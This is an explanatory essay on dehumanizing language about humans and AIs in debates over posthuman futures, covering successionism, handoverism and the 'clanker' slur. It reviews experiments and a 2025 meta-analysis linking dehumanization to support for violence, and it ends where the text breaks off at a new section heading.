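# Dehumanizing Rhetoric About Humans and AIs, and Trust in Debates Over Posthuman Futures

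## What dehumanizing language is and where it enters debates about posthuman futures

Dehumanizing language is speech or writing that likens people to animals, machines, disease or objects, regardless of what the speaker believes about them. Scholars have mostly studied it in wars, genocides, slavery and hostility to immigrants. It also appears in arguments about posthuman futures, in which beings other than present-day humans, such as AIs or heavily altered people, would have the leading role. People in these arguments have to address what humans and machines are worth, and some do it by belittling one or the other.

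On 5 October 2026, Tesla chief executive Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system, and Musk was using the term for humanity. Many readers took him to mean that AI should replace humans, according to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in alarm that Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines".

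Other speakers belittle the machines. "Clanker", a Star Wars insult for robots, spread across TikTok and Instagram in the summer of 2025. Michigan Public's *It's 2025, the year we decided we need a widespread slur for robots* (2025) describes a video in which a couple shout the word at a delivery robot as they drive past. US Senator Ruben Gallego used the word that same summer to promote a bill that would let callers avoid automated phone agents.

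Hearing "biological bootloader" may change whether a listener believes that Musk wishes people well. The senator's use of "clanker" may make him or her sound like a defender of ordinary callers, or like someone who can't be serious about technology.

### Two ways of denying humanness

Philosophers disagree about what dehumanization is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dehumanization* (2025) describes one school that defines it as treating people in ways that harm their humanity, and another that defines it as a way of thinking about them. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner distinguishes dehumanizing behavior, thought and depiction, and allows that any of them can occur without the others. For example, a company can treat workers as interchangeable parts without ever insulting them. For studying rhetoric, the useful sense is regarding or describing people as not human, or as less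 than fully human.

The words "less than fully" matter because most psychologists now think of dehumanization as a matter of degree. In *A Process Account of Dehumanization*, Vaes, Dapor and colleagues (2026) write that an observer can grant someone certain human capacities and deny or discount others. Blatant dehumanization is the open and conscious kind. Researchers usually measure it by showing participants a picture of human evolution, from an ape-like figure to an upright modern human, and asking them to rate how "evolved" a group is from 0 to 100.

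Much of this research uses a distinction from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who argued in *Dehumanization* (2006) that people hold two ideas of humanness. The first covers the qualities that separate humans from animals: civility, refinement, self-control, moral sensibility and higher thought. The second covers qualities that people consider typical of humans and deeply rooted in them, even if animals share them, such as emotion, warmth, curiosity and a will of one's own. Animalistic dehumanization means seeing people as deficient in the first set of qualities, and hence as coarse, childish or ruled by appetite. Mechanistic dehumanization means seeing them as deficient in warmth, feeling and will, and hence as cold, rigid and replaceable.

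Haslam had some evidence that human uniqueness and human nature are separate ideas. In three studies, he and his colleagues asked participants how far various personality traits were unique to humans and how far they were part of human nature. The two sets of ratings were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated. In a word-association task, participants linked artists more readily with animals and businesspeople more readily with automata. Nobody persecutes artists or businesspeople as such, so the result suggests that mild forms of dehumanization can occur without hatred.

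Haslam also expected the two forms to involve different emotions. Likening people to animals tends to go with disgust and contempt and places them below the speaker, while likening them to machines goes with indifference and places them at a distance.

"Biological bootloader" is fairly clearly mechanistic, and it seems to express indifference rather than loathing, since a bootloader is not needed once the computer is running. But findings about how people speak of their enemies may not apply to it. Psychologists nearly always study what one group of humans thinks of another, whereas Musk's phrase describes all humans, including Musk, as inferior to a machine that does not yet exist.

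"Clanker" fits even less well. A robot has no humanity to deny, so insulting it isn't dehumanization. The linguist Adam Aleksic told the US broadcaster NPR that the effect is nearly the reverse, since people who use a slur for robots must first treat them as something a slur can demean. Many of the jokes do this by casting robots as second-class citizens and borrowing stereotypes from American racism. They are therefore anthropomorphic language, which attributes human abilities or traits to a machine.

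### Belief, metaphor and insult

Two people can call a third an animal and mean quite different things. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith, in *How Dehumanization Works* (2022), an essay for a Cardiff University blog, places the difference in the speaker's mind. His example of literal belief is Werner Catel, a German pediatrician who defended doctors accused of murdering disabled children under the Nazis. Catel told *Der Spiegel* in 1964 that the children were not humans, only "beings that were merely procreated by humans". Smith finds it hard to suppose that Catel was speaking figuratively. He also concedes that dehumanizing talk is sometimes, perhaps very often, figurative: a way to degrade people whom the speaker knows perfectly well to be human. (Some critics go further and hold that what psychologists measure as dehumanization is mostly strong dislike.)

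Musk's phrase shows how little a metaphor reveals by itself. In August 2014, as Arena's *The Silicon Man* records, he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but thought it increasingly probable that they were. In April 2025 he repeated the observation without the hope, and by October 2026 he was calling the outcome a success. His stated attitude went from dread to something that sounds a lot like approval, but the metaphor stayed the same. He presumably never thought that people are literally software, but he may be using the metaphor to express a literal belief that humanity's role is to start something greater and then stop mattering.

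Dehumanizing language can do harm even when the speaker means it only figuratively. Vaes and colleagues note that stereotypes influence people whether or not they are true, and argue that dehumanization likewise "does not need to be literal, to be real".

Theorists disagree about how closely demonizing is related to dehumanization. Smith counts it as dehumanization when it portrays the target as a monster, both threatening and subhuman. He objects that the standard psychological models miss such cases, because Nazi ideologues saw Jews as intelligent and highly competent, not as people lacking mental capacity. But a plain accusation of evil need not deny the target's humanity, and may even depend on it. The philosopher Kate Manne, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites on this point, observes that only a human being makes sense as a rival, a usurper or a traitor. Someone who calls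 the head of an AI company a traitor to the species credits him with choice and responsibility.

Labels that are merely derogatory are further from dehumanizing language. "Doomer", for a person who thinks AI may well cause human extinction, mocks that person's judgment or temperament. "Speciesist", for a person who gives a being's interests more or less weight because of its species, is a moral accusation when used against people who put humans first. Prospect's *Is it okay to say clanker?* (2025) lists "slopper" and "second-hand thinker" among new insults for people who rely too heavily on chatbots. "Second-hand thinker" comes closest to dehumanizing, since it suggests someone with no thoughts of their own. All of these labels may anger their targets and lose the speaker goodwill, but ordinary contempt would explain such an effect, so a researcher who found it could not attribute it to dehumanization.

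### Who is arguing

*Successionists* think it acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity* reports on a New York symposium of people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and think it wrong to hold the machines back. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* uses the term more broadly, for ideologies that frame the replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Including "inevitable" needs care, since a person can expect an outcome and hate it, as Musk apparently did in 2014.

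*Transhumanists* want to use technology to transform human beings, for instance by ending aging or merging minds with machines. In an interview discussed in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025), the investor Peter Thiel said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Many who share that hope reject successionism because they want the posthumans to be continuations of themselves. But Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that both transhumanists and successionists expect posthumans to displace the biological species, and that the narrower label "successionism" hides how common this expectation is.

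*Accelerationists* want AI developed as fast as possible. The best-known group is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022. Its supporters range from people who mainly dislike regulation to those who would be content with a machine successor. *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes a declaration of "no affinity for biological humans" from one of the group's websites.

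*AI safety advocates* are the researchers, organizations and campaigners who warn of severe harm from advanced AI and try to reduce it. Outsiders often see them as enemies of technology. *Transhumanism and AI toward prosperity or extinction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this. It argues that nobody calls a civil engineer "anti-bridge" for making sure bridges stay up, and points out that many early safety thinkers were enthusiastic about technology and sympathetic to transhumanism.

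Some people in the safety camp hold views closer to those of the successionists than the camps' names suggest. In late 2026, a dispute began over "handoverism", the belief that humanity should give control of its future to a very powerful AI. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) reports the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports a handover. This is one observer's estimate, and Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has rejected handoverism. People can also accept a handover without contempt for humans. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an AI developer who expected rule by a benevolent machine and did not prefer it, but thought it much better than everyone dying.

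*Critics of present AI harms* concentrate on things companies already do, such as surveillance, using biased data, and relying on hidden, badly paid labor. Dehumanization is a central complaint of the linguist Emily Bender, one of the most prominent of these critics. She thinks engineers who describe the brain as a computer elevate the machine at the expense of the human. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of 'AI'*, Bender (2024) objects in particular to an argument by the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who compared language models to Deafblind people to suggest that the models, too, might form concepts without the usual senses. Although he meant to raise the standing of the models, she argues that the comparison lowers the standing of disabled people.

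*Advocates of AI welfare* hold that some AI systems have, or may come to have, interests that deserve moral weight. Their reasoning resembles the philosopher Peter Singer's case for animals, which holds that a creature's interests count regardless of its species. Disability scholars have long objected, on grounds much like Bender's, to Singer's comparisons between animals and people with severe cognitive disabilities. People who have had to fight for their own place in the moral circle can hear an argument for including more beings as a threat to remove them.

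### Four questions about effects

Someone who calls a remark like Musk's dangerous may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Surveys can help test whether dehumanizing language predicts hostility. A researcher asks the same people how human they consider a group and whether they would support violence against it, then checks whether the ratings still predict the support after accounting for dislike. Researchers can also use historical texts. *Dehumanization and mass violence* tracks how Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945 described the mental capacities of Jews, before and during the Holocaust. Language that reliably predicted hostility would be a valuable warning sign even if it didn't cause any. In the AI debate, though, it is not obvious what the language should predict. Among people who like the bootloader metaphor, a willingness to gamble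 with human lives seems a more natural thing to expect than support for attacking somebody.

Dehumanizing language might *cause* hostility, or *license* it by making it seem permitted or justified, rather than merely accompany it. Surveys can't settle this, because the hostility may come first: some scholars argue that killers come to dehumanize their victims in the course of killing them, partly to live with what they have done. Experiments can test it more directly. Researchers randomly assign readers to a dehumanizing description or to an equally negative one that leaves the target human, then compare how much harm each group endorses. *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae and colleagues, 2025) used both methods for this reason, with surveys to test for the association and an experiment to test for the cause. Even a well-designed experiment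 normally measures what people say they would support, not what they do.

To study what listeners conclude about the *speaker*, an experimenter varies the remark and asks the audience to rate the person who made it. Trust is the belief that someone is competent, honest and well-disposed, and a remark can damage one of these and leave the others intact. For example, when the columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel in an interview whether he would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated at length before he said yes. A listener could still think him a shrewd judge of technology and credit him with honesty for not reciting the expected answer, but doubt that he cares what happens to people. A less charitable listener could attribute the final "yes" to embarrassment and doubt his honesty too. A poll with a single item on "trust" would not distinguish these reactions.

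Evidence of how people react to being dehumanized can only come from those people, through surveys or through experiments that show them how others speak of them. Psychologists use the term meta-dehumanization for the belief that another group sees one's own as less than human. Giner-Sorolla (2023) notes in a review that people who feel dehumanized can react with negative emotions, and there is some evidence that they dehumanize the other side in return. They may also leave the conversation. Bender helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrot" for language models, and people now ask her how they can know that she isn't one. She has decided not to talk with anyone who won't take her humanity as a starting point.

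## Experiments on whether dehumanizing descriptions make readers more hostile

Experiments are the best way to test whether dehumanizing descriptions cause hostility, but psychologists have run fewer of them than surveys. The best-known experiment is half a century old.

### Electric shocks for a "rotten bunch"

In 1975 the psychologists Albert Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson published *Disinhibition of Aggression Through Diffusion of Responsibility and Dehumanization of Victims*. Their participants supervised a group working on decision problems. When the group did badly, the supervisors punished it with an electric shock and chose how strong it would be. Nobody actually received a shock, but the supervisors didn't know that.

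Before the session began, some supervisors overheard research assistants call the people they were going to supervise "an animalistic rotten bunch". Others heard them described as perceptive and understanding, and the rest heard no description. The supervisors then had ten occasions to punish, and Bandura and his colleagues recorded the strength of the shocks the supervisors chose.

The "animalistic" group got the strongest shocks and the praised group the weakest, and the gap grew as the session went on. Zimbardo (2008), the psychologist who ran the Stanford prison experiment, said in a talk titled *The Lucifer Effect in Business* that supervisors who had heard no label started with low shocks and leveled off, while those who had heard the animal label also started low but kept increasing the shocks.

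Bandura thought that most people refrain from cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it, and that they escape this self-censure when they stop seeing the victim as a person with feelings and hopes. A dehumanizing label would therefore make it easier to give strong shocks. Some of what the supervisors said supports him. Those who were personally responsible for punishing the praised group rarely made excuses for punishment, and all of them disapproved of it. Those who shared responsibility for punishing the "animalistic" group often justified it, and supervisors who made excuses gave harsher shocks than those who disapproved. But people who have just given a strong shock have a motive to justify it, so the excuses may have come after the cruelty.

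The experimenters varied the overheard remark, whether supervisors set the shocks alone or as a group, and whether punishment improved the performance of the group being shocked. Zimbardo told his audience that only the remark varied, and concluded that "names can kill you". But supervisors were especially harsh when they shared responsibility and had heard the animal label, and they increased the shocks steeply against the "animalistic" group when punishment usually failed. Much of the label's effect therefore appeared in circumstances that already made cruelty easier.

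The wording is the more serious problem. Supervisors who heard "perceptive and understanding" had a reason to go easy on the group, so the praise might explain the difference between that group and the "animalistic" one. The comparison with supervisors who heard no description partly addresses this, because they also gave weaker shocks than those who heard the animal label. But they had heard nothing bad about the group either. "Rotten" is an ordinary insult, and the assistants might have produced the same shocks by calling the group lazy and rotten. The experiment can't separate the effect of likening people to animals from the effect of insulting them.

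Participants in this experiment thought they were causing real pain, which is one advantage it has over the later experiments described below, in which researchers asked people what they would support.

### Adding snakes and vermin to a sentence

In *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability*, Enock and Over (2023) set out to repeat the comparison without the praise. They invented two political parties, the MRP and the NLP, and told 208 adults in the UK that the parties were fighting a close election in a Southern European country. Each participant read ten short quotations from voters about one party and, later, ten about the other. In each set, seven were unfriendly to the party and three were filler.

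Enock and Over added an animal slur to each unfriendly quotation about one of the two parties. One voter thought that "those snakes the NLP are driving forward a shaky campaign". In the plain version, the voter had the same opinion without mentioning snakes. Other quotations used apes, cockroaches, dogs, pigs, rats and vermin, all common in real propaganda. The researchers rotated which party received the slurs, which set of sentences contained them and which set came first, so none of these could explain a difference.

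Participants then answered four questions about whether they would sign a petition to dissolve the party, whether they would attend a protest against it, and how severely its funding and its use of social media should be limited. Enock and Over counted all of these as harm because they could damage the party. They left out violence because participants had no way of meeting a member of a fictional party.

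On a scale from 0 to 100, average support for harm was 58.2 for the party with the slurs and 47.3 for the other. The difference was about half a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.52), which psychologists usually call a medium effect.

Eleven points is a large difference for seven animal words to make, but an opinion formed a minute ago is much easier to change than one about a real party or ethnic group. Participants also saw both versions, so some may have noticed that only one party was described this way and guessed the study's purpose. The score of 47.3 is already high for a party that voters had criticized only mildly, which suggests that people are fairly willing to support petitions and funding limits when the target doesn't exist.

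### Less human, or just worse?

The study's main purpose was to find out why slurs have this effect. Readers may come to see the party's members as less human and feel freer to harm them, or they may simply come to think of the members as bad people.

Dislike and dehumanization are hard to tell apart with the usual measures. Haslam lists qualities that separate humans from animals, such as civility, refinement and self-control, and nearly all of them are positive. Anyone who dislikes a group will rate it low on civility, so a researcher who asks only about such qualities will record the dislike as dehumanization.

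Enock and Over therefore chose 20 traits that varied in whether people consider them unique to humans and whether they are good to have. "Civilized" and "cultured" are uniquely human and good, while "corrupt" and "arrogant" are uniquely human and bad. "Calm" and "curious" are good traits that humans share with other animals, and "stupid" is a bad one. If slurs make people seem less human, ratings of both the good and the bad uniquely human traits should fall, because an animal such as a rat can't be corrupt. If slurs instead make people seem worse, ratings of the bad uniquely human traits should rise.

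Participants rated the party described with slurs lower on good traits and higher on bad ones, both for uniquely human traits and for traits shared with animals. With good and bad traits combined, the two parties got about the same ratings for uniquely human traits, but the party described with slurs got higher ratings for traits shared with animals. This is the only result that looks a little like dehumanization.

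Enock and Over then tested which changes in the trait ratings predicted greater support for harm. For each participant, they subtracted support for harming the other party from support for harming the party described with slurs, which gave the amount of support the slurs had added. They did the same subtraction for the trait ratings.

Changes in good traits accounted for about 55 percent of the variation in added harm, and changes in bad traits for about 48 percent. Each point that a party lost on good traits went with about 0.8 points of added harm. Changes in uniquely human traits and changes in traits shared with animals each accounted for almost none of the variation.

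A second study, with another 208 people, replaced the traits with emotions. It tested infrahumanization theory, which holds that people subtly dehumanize outsiders by denying them emotions that only humans feel, such as pride, nostalgia or guilt. Readers again showed more support for harming the party described with slurs, at 50.6 against 42.0 (*d* = 0.41). They thought its members felt less joy and admiration and more anger and envy, although only admiration and envy count as uniquely human. Changes in desirable emotions accounted for about 31 percent of the variation in added support for harm, and changes in undesirable ones for about 40 percent. Whether the emotions were uniquely human again accounted for almost none of it, and this time there was no overall rise in the emotions shared with animals.

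Enock and Over conclude that animal slurs work as metaphors, which make a group look antisocial without making it look less human.

This is decent evidence, but the 55 percent is less impressive than it sounds. Someone who has come to dislike a party will rate its members as less open-minded and be happier to see its funding cut. Both answers may express that same dislike, which would explain why one predicts the other. The researchers randomized the slurs, so we can conclude that the slurs caused the extra hostility. But the claim that they did so by making the parties seem less likable depends on a correlation, because likability wasn't randomized.

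The near-zero figures are also problematic because the score for uniquely human traits averages good traits, whose ratings went down, with bad traits, whose ratings went up. These changes largely cancel, so most participants' scores barely changed, and a score that barely changes can't predict much. Readers did rate the party lower on admirable human capacities, such as reason and moral sense, and a defender of Haslam's theory might say that this is the loss that matters and that the average hides it. But readers also rated the party lower on admirable traits that animals share, and a theory about lost humanity doesn't explain why describing a party as "rats" would lower those ratings.

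Enock and Over didn't use the ape-to-human picture with which researchers measure blatant dehumanization, and they accept that slurs may dehumanize a group in ways their own measures would miss. Nor did they include a party that voters had insulted in purely human terms. The plain quotations contained criticism but no abuse, so the eleven points are the effect of adding abuse that happens to mention animals. "They are crooks" might have added just as much. In this respect the study solves only half of Bandura's problem: the praise is gone, but the insult and the animal still arrive together. (It also leaves open what readers thought of the voters who talked this way.)

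Studies of how people perceive others, without slurs, support the same conclusion. In 2013 Bastian and colleagues reported that people wanted harsher punishment for violent criminals whom they dehumanized more. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* re-examines that finding. In its first study, participants read about invented criminals and said how harshly each should be punished. They also rated the criminals on traits that distinguish humans from animals, such as "refined", and from machines, such as "interpersonally warm". The researchers concluded that punishment decisions are predicted by how many bad traits people see in a criminal, rather than how many human traits they deny.

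In a thesis on these theories, Brennan reached the same conclusion about harm in general. Brennan also tested whether people deny outsiders human emotions *after* harming them, to excuse the harm, and didn't find the pattern that infrahumanization theory predicts. Participants thought that harmed outsiders felt negative emotions, whether or not those emotions were uniquely human. Much of this evidence comes from Over and her collaborators, so confirmation from researchers who expect the opposite result would be useful.

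### Language about immigrants

Using an invented party keeps readers' old grudges from affecting the results, but it also gives them no reason to care about the party. The political scientist Stephen Utych tested language about a real group in *How Dehumanization Influences Attitudes toward Immigrants* (2018). In survey experiments, he gave some respondents text that described immigrants in dehumanizing terms and gave others text without those terms. Those who read the dehumanizing text expressed more negative attitudes on immigration. Utych attributes part of the effect to increased anger and disgust toward immigrants.

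Americans hear about immigration constantly, and most already have an opinion about it. A short text still had an effect in Utych's study, which makes it harder to dismiss Enock and Over's result as limited to made-up parties. However, Utych measured opinions about immigration, not willingness to hurt anyone.

Respondents' anger and disgust don't establish how the language works. Haslam expected comparisons with animals to cause disgust. Anger fits less well, because people usually get angry with someone they hold responsible, and they don't hold cockroaches responsible. Respondents who became angry at immigrants probably still thought of them as people who had chosen to do something wrong. As with the traits in Enock and Over's work, Utych could randomize the text but not the feelings, so the role of anger and disgust is less certain than the overall effect.

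### Vermin and traitors

Over had already criticized the standard theory on historical grounds in *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis* (2020). Propagandists who call their victims rats also call them enemies, criminals and traitors, often in the same text. Like Manne, Over points out that only humans can be criminals or traitors, so these accusations would undermine an attempt to persuade an audience that the victims are not human. The mixture makes more sense if the aim is to make the audience hate and fear the victims, since both "rat" and "traitor" can do that.

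She also observes that propagandists compare their own side to nonhuman things. The Nazi children's book *Der Giftpilz* ("The Poisonous Mushroom") compares good people to good mushrooms and bad people to poisonous ones. Since both groups are compared to mushrooms, the insult must lie in the poison. Different animals also convey different insults. Calling people apes suggests that they are stupid, while calling them snakes suggests that they are treacherous, which is hardly a sign of being less human.

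Jeroen Vaes, Maria Paola Paladino and Haslam replied in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization* (2021) that most psychological research on dehumanization measures how people perceive others, not the language they use. A poster that calls its victims both rats and traitors is therefore not a counterexample to a theory about perception. Vaes and colleagues argue in more recent work that dehumanization comes in degrees, which offers another defense. A person can credit a group with cunning and still deny it warmth or conscience.

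The philosopher Smith, who thinks many dehumanizers mean what they say, believes instead that people can regard someone as human and subhuman at the same time. He thinks this contradiction makes the victim seem monstrous. His view would explain why "vermin" and "traitor" appear side by side.

Over responded to her critics in *Falsifying the Dehumanization Hypothesis* (2021). As the title suggests, she worries that the theory has become too flexible to be falsified. If denying a group human qualities counts as dehumanization, and crediting the group with them is compatible with dehumanization, then the theory's defenders need to specify what evidence would count against it.

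Over makes the stronger case about the effects of language. The point about perception is fair, but if the research is mostly about perception, people can't cite it as proof that dehumanizing *words* do damage. The idea that humanness comes in degrees is plausible, and it can be tested if someone specifies in advance which qualities a slur should remove. Enock and Over did that for two leading theories, and neither theory's prediction held up.

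These results count less against Smith's view, mainly because the experiments barely test it. Participants were unlikely to conclude from ten remarks by voters that members of the MRP were literally subhuman. Real propaganda goes on for years, with official backing, and often while violence is already under way. Some scholars think its main function at that stage is to make the violence seem normal or to justify what people have already done. An online study lasting about twelve minutes can't test whether propaganda works this way.

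Over's account does not excuse calling people vermin. She agrees that such slurs make audiences more hostile, and her experiments with Enock are among the best evidence that they do. But if slurs work by making people seem wicked or disgusting, as she argues, then "traitor" and "murderer" may be just as dangerous as animal slurs and deserve as much attention, and a rule against dehumanizing language would not cover them. Enock and Over say that future research should compare the two kinds of abuse.

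The dislike account also suggests that some dehumanizing language may provoke little hostility. The quoted slurs all named animals that people associate with filth, danger or stupidity. A phrase like "biological bootloader" contains no accusation, and accepting it gives a reader no obvious reason to think humans more corrupt or arrogant. It might instead make human lives seem to matter less, but petitions and funding limits would be a poor way to detect that.

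## The 2025 meta-analysis of dehumanizing beliefs and support for violence

The animal slurs that Enock and Over tested made readers more hostile but didn't clearly make the target seem less human. In 2025, Landry and colleagues studied the separate question of whether people who already think of a group as less than human are more willing to support violence than people who simply hate it. They combined earlier studies, surveyed seven populations and ran an experiment, though much of their evidence depends on a single picture.

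### The Ascent of Man scale

In *The Ascent of Man* (2015), Nour Kteily, Emile Bruneau, Adam Waytz and Sarah Cotterill introduced a measure of blatant dehumanization based on the familiar row of figures from ape to upright human, which began as an illustration in a 1960s Time-Life book. Participants see five silhouettes above a list of groups and rate each group's average member on a slider from 0 to 100.

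Kellogg Insight's *The Danger of Dehumanizing Others* (2015) reports that the 201 Americans in the first study gave Europeans an average of 91.9 out of 100, Americans 91.5, Mexican immigrants 83.7, Arabs 80.9 and Muslims 77.6. Since Americans didn't give even their own group 100, the gaps between groups are more informative than the scores themselves. The gaps can also change quickly. Two months before the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, Americans rated Arabs about 10 points below Americans. The gap was nearly 16 points right after the bombing and roughly 10 again six months later, although the researchers surveyed different people each time.

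Critics would say that the extra points in April 2013 reflected anger, since nobody had learned anything new about the evolution of Arabs. Someone who is furious with a group may pull a slider toward the ape at one end just to be rude. In that case, a correlation between low ratings and support for violence would show only that people support violence against groups they detest. Johannes Lang, a researcher at the Danish institute DIIS, has a broader objection. According to DIIS's *Importance of dehumanization has been exaggerated in study of violence* (2020), he suspects that the concept of dehumanization distorts the history of collective violence more than it clarifies it.

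Some evidence supports the critics' reading of the slider. In *Why we dehumanize illegal immigrants*, Markowitz and Slovic (2021) had 672 Americans rate such immigrants either with a slider or by clicking on one of the five figures. The slider produced lower ratings. Nudging a slider a little to the left is an easy way to register disapproval, whereas clicking on a hunched figure forces people to think about what they are claiming. Markowitz and Slovic also asked the 125 people who had given less than the top rating why they had done so, and concluded that most of these ratings partly reflected feelings about immigrants or a wish to see them punished. But in *Ascent of Humans*, a study of 1,751 people in Poland, the position of the slider's dot made no difference to the ratings, and filling in the scale didn't make people more prejudiced.

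### Pooling 120 studies

Landry and colleagues combined the results of 120 studies, with 128,022 participants in total, that measured support for violence along with dehumanization, dislike or both. They counted anything from cold feelings to hatred, racism or homophobia as dislike.

The meta-analysis reports each result as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when two things have no linear relationship and 1 when they have a perfect positive one. The average correlation with support for violence was .35 for dehumanization and .16 for dislike. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two things share, so dehumanization accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in support for violence, and dislike for less than 3 percent.

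But dehumanization and dislike also go together (*r* = .40). People who place a group near the ape may support violence only because they also hate it. To check this, the researchers put both into one regression, which estimates how support for violence changes with one of them while the other stays fixed. Imagine a thousand people who all dislike a group equally but differ in how human they think it is. If those who think it less human still support more violence, dehumanization has what statisticians call a unique effect. (The word "effect" is misleading here, because the method can't tell whether dehumanization causes anything.)

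Dehumanization predicted support for violence almost as strongly after controlling for dislike, with a coefficient (beta) of .30. If two people are equal on dislike but one is a standard deviation higher on dehumanization, that person's support for violence would be expected to be 0.30 standard deviations higher. The coefficient for dislike was .04, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

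With only two predictors, anyone can roughly reproduce this from three correlations. The formula for dehumanization is

$$\beta_{D} = \frac{r_{DV} - r_{LV}\, r_{DL}}{1 - r_{DL}^2}$$

where *D* is dehumanization, *L* is dislike and *V* is support for violence. For this step the researchers averaged the correlations in a slightly different way and got .32 for dehumanization and violence, .15 for dislike and violence, and .38 for dehumanization and dislike. These give about .31 for dehumanization and, with the roles of *D* and *L* swapped, about .03 for dislike.

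The formula's results depend heavily on the .15 correlation for dislike. Most of the dislike results (63 percent) came from mild measures, such as a "feeling thermometer" on which people rate how warm or cold they feel toward a group, and these correlated with support for violence at only .09. Intense emotions such as anger and hatred correlated at .25, and prejudiced attitudes at .33, about as strongly as dehumanization. If we replace .15 with .33 and keep the other numbers the same, the formula gives about .23 for dehumanization and .24 for dislike. This estimate is crude, since prejudice may overlap with dehumanization more than cold feelings do. But it suggests that the meta-analysis shows dehumanization is more than mild dislike, without showing that dislike is irrelevant.

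The link between dehumanization and support for violence was stronger for wartime and national enemies (.43) than for political opponents (.26). It remained when the researchers accounted for aggressive personality, conservatism and several similar traits, one at a time.

Forty-one of the 88 sources were datasets from the team's own earlier work, most of them unpublished, which might worry readers. The *Supplemental Material for The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* gives averages of .36 for dehumanization, hardly a change, and .22 for dislike when the unpublished datasets are excluded. A more serious limit is that 97 percent of the results came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany.

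The studies also measured attitudes almost exclusively. For the few results on actual aggression or past violence, the supplement gives an average correlation with dehumanization of .13, with a confidence interval from −.49 to .67, which is too wide to show whether the relationship is positive or negative. Only 5 percent of the dehumanization results came from ratings of machine-like traits, such as being cold like a robot, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about mechanistic dehumanization.

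### Surveys during wars

Landry and colleagues knew that their measures of dislike were weak and that they had data from few countries, so they collected seven new samples, totaling 3,773 people, in four settings with violent conflict or a serious threat of it. The Israelis and Palestinians answered in November 2023, about a month after the Hamas attack of October 7. This time the researchers asked about contempt, anger, disgust and hatred as well as cold feelings, and about whether the other group was immoral or stupid. To measure dehumanization, they combined the ape-to-human picture with statements about the group's members, such as that they "don't seem truly human".

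The questions about violence were extreme. Russians and Ukrainians were asked whether their side should execute captured soldiers or bomb major cities even if many civilians died. Israelis and Palestinians were asked whether their side should kill everyone on the other side. Hindus and Muslims in India rated the killing of extremists from the other religion.

| Sample | Whom they rated | Unique link with support for violence (beta) | Rated the group 70 or lower | Of those, meant it literally |
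|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans (396) | Russian soldiers, Islamic terrorists, pedophiles | .36 | 55% | 58% |
| Russians (548) | Ukrainians | .25 | 15% | 42% |
| Ukrainians (534) | Russians | .40 | 71% | 67% |
| Israelis (900) | Palestinians | .31 | 38% | 54% |
| Palestinians (426) | Israelis | .35 | not reported | not asked |
| Indian Hindus (484) | Muslims | .14 | 20% | 56% |
| Indian Muslims (485) | Hindus | .25 | 13% | 56% |

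Dehumanization predicted support for violence in every sample, even with all the dislike measures in the same regression. In one-by-one comparisons with the other predictors, it was significantly stronger 69 percent of the time and never significantly weaker. This is the best evidence against the view that a low rating is just another way of expressing hatred. If it were, controlling for the direct questions about hatred and disgust should have removed most of the link.

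The Palestinian sample is the weakest, because 83 percent of those who started the survey dropped out or failed its checks, and most of the rest lived in Jordan. None of the seven surveys can show whether dehumanizing beliefs or support for violence came first. A Ukrainian whose town Russia has shelled, for example, may want revenge before coming to think of Russians as less than human.

### Did they mean it?

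To check the critics' suspicion, the researchers also asked respondents what they had meant by their ratings. In six samples, anyone who had rated a group at 70 or lower was reminded of that rating and asked to choose between two explanations. They could say they had answered metaphorically, to express some other attitude about people they considered fully human, or literally, because "in some sense" they believed the group was truly less than human. Of the 1,180 people who chose, 59 percent said they had answered literally. They made up about a fifth of everyone in those six samples.

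Those who said "literally" also scored 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale of support for violence than those who said "metaphorically", with the ratings and the dislike measures held constant.

Many people therefore seem to mean their dehumanizing answers literally, although 41 percent said they were a metaphor. But the phrase "in some sense" makes the result hard to interpret. In *Normative dehumanization and the ordinary concept of a true human*, Phillips distinguishes thinking that someone isn't biologically human from thinking that he lacks the deep commitment to good values that makes a "true" human. A respondent who thinks the second about a terrorist could honestly choose "literally" while knowing that the terrorist is *Homo sapiens*. When Landry and colleagues asked people to explain their answers, many of those who dehumanized a group literally described it as evil or depraved.

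The psychologist Paul Bloom objects that this stretches the word too far. As Phillips quotes him, if seeing someone as evil is enough to dehumanize them, then so is "the attribution of any negative trait" if the trait is sufficiently serious. Phillips answers that in four studies, denying that people were true humans was distinct from disliking them and predicted hostility on its own. Bloom still seems right about the word "literally". Some of the 59 percent probably believe something about biology or souls, and others are making an unusually severe moral judgment, but the survey doesn't show how many do each.

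### Humanizing Russian soldiers

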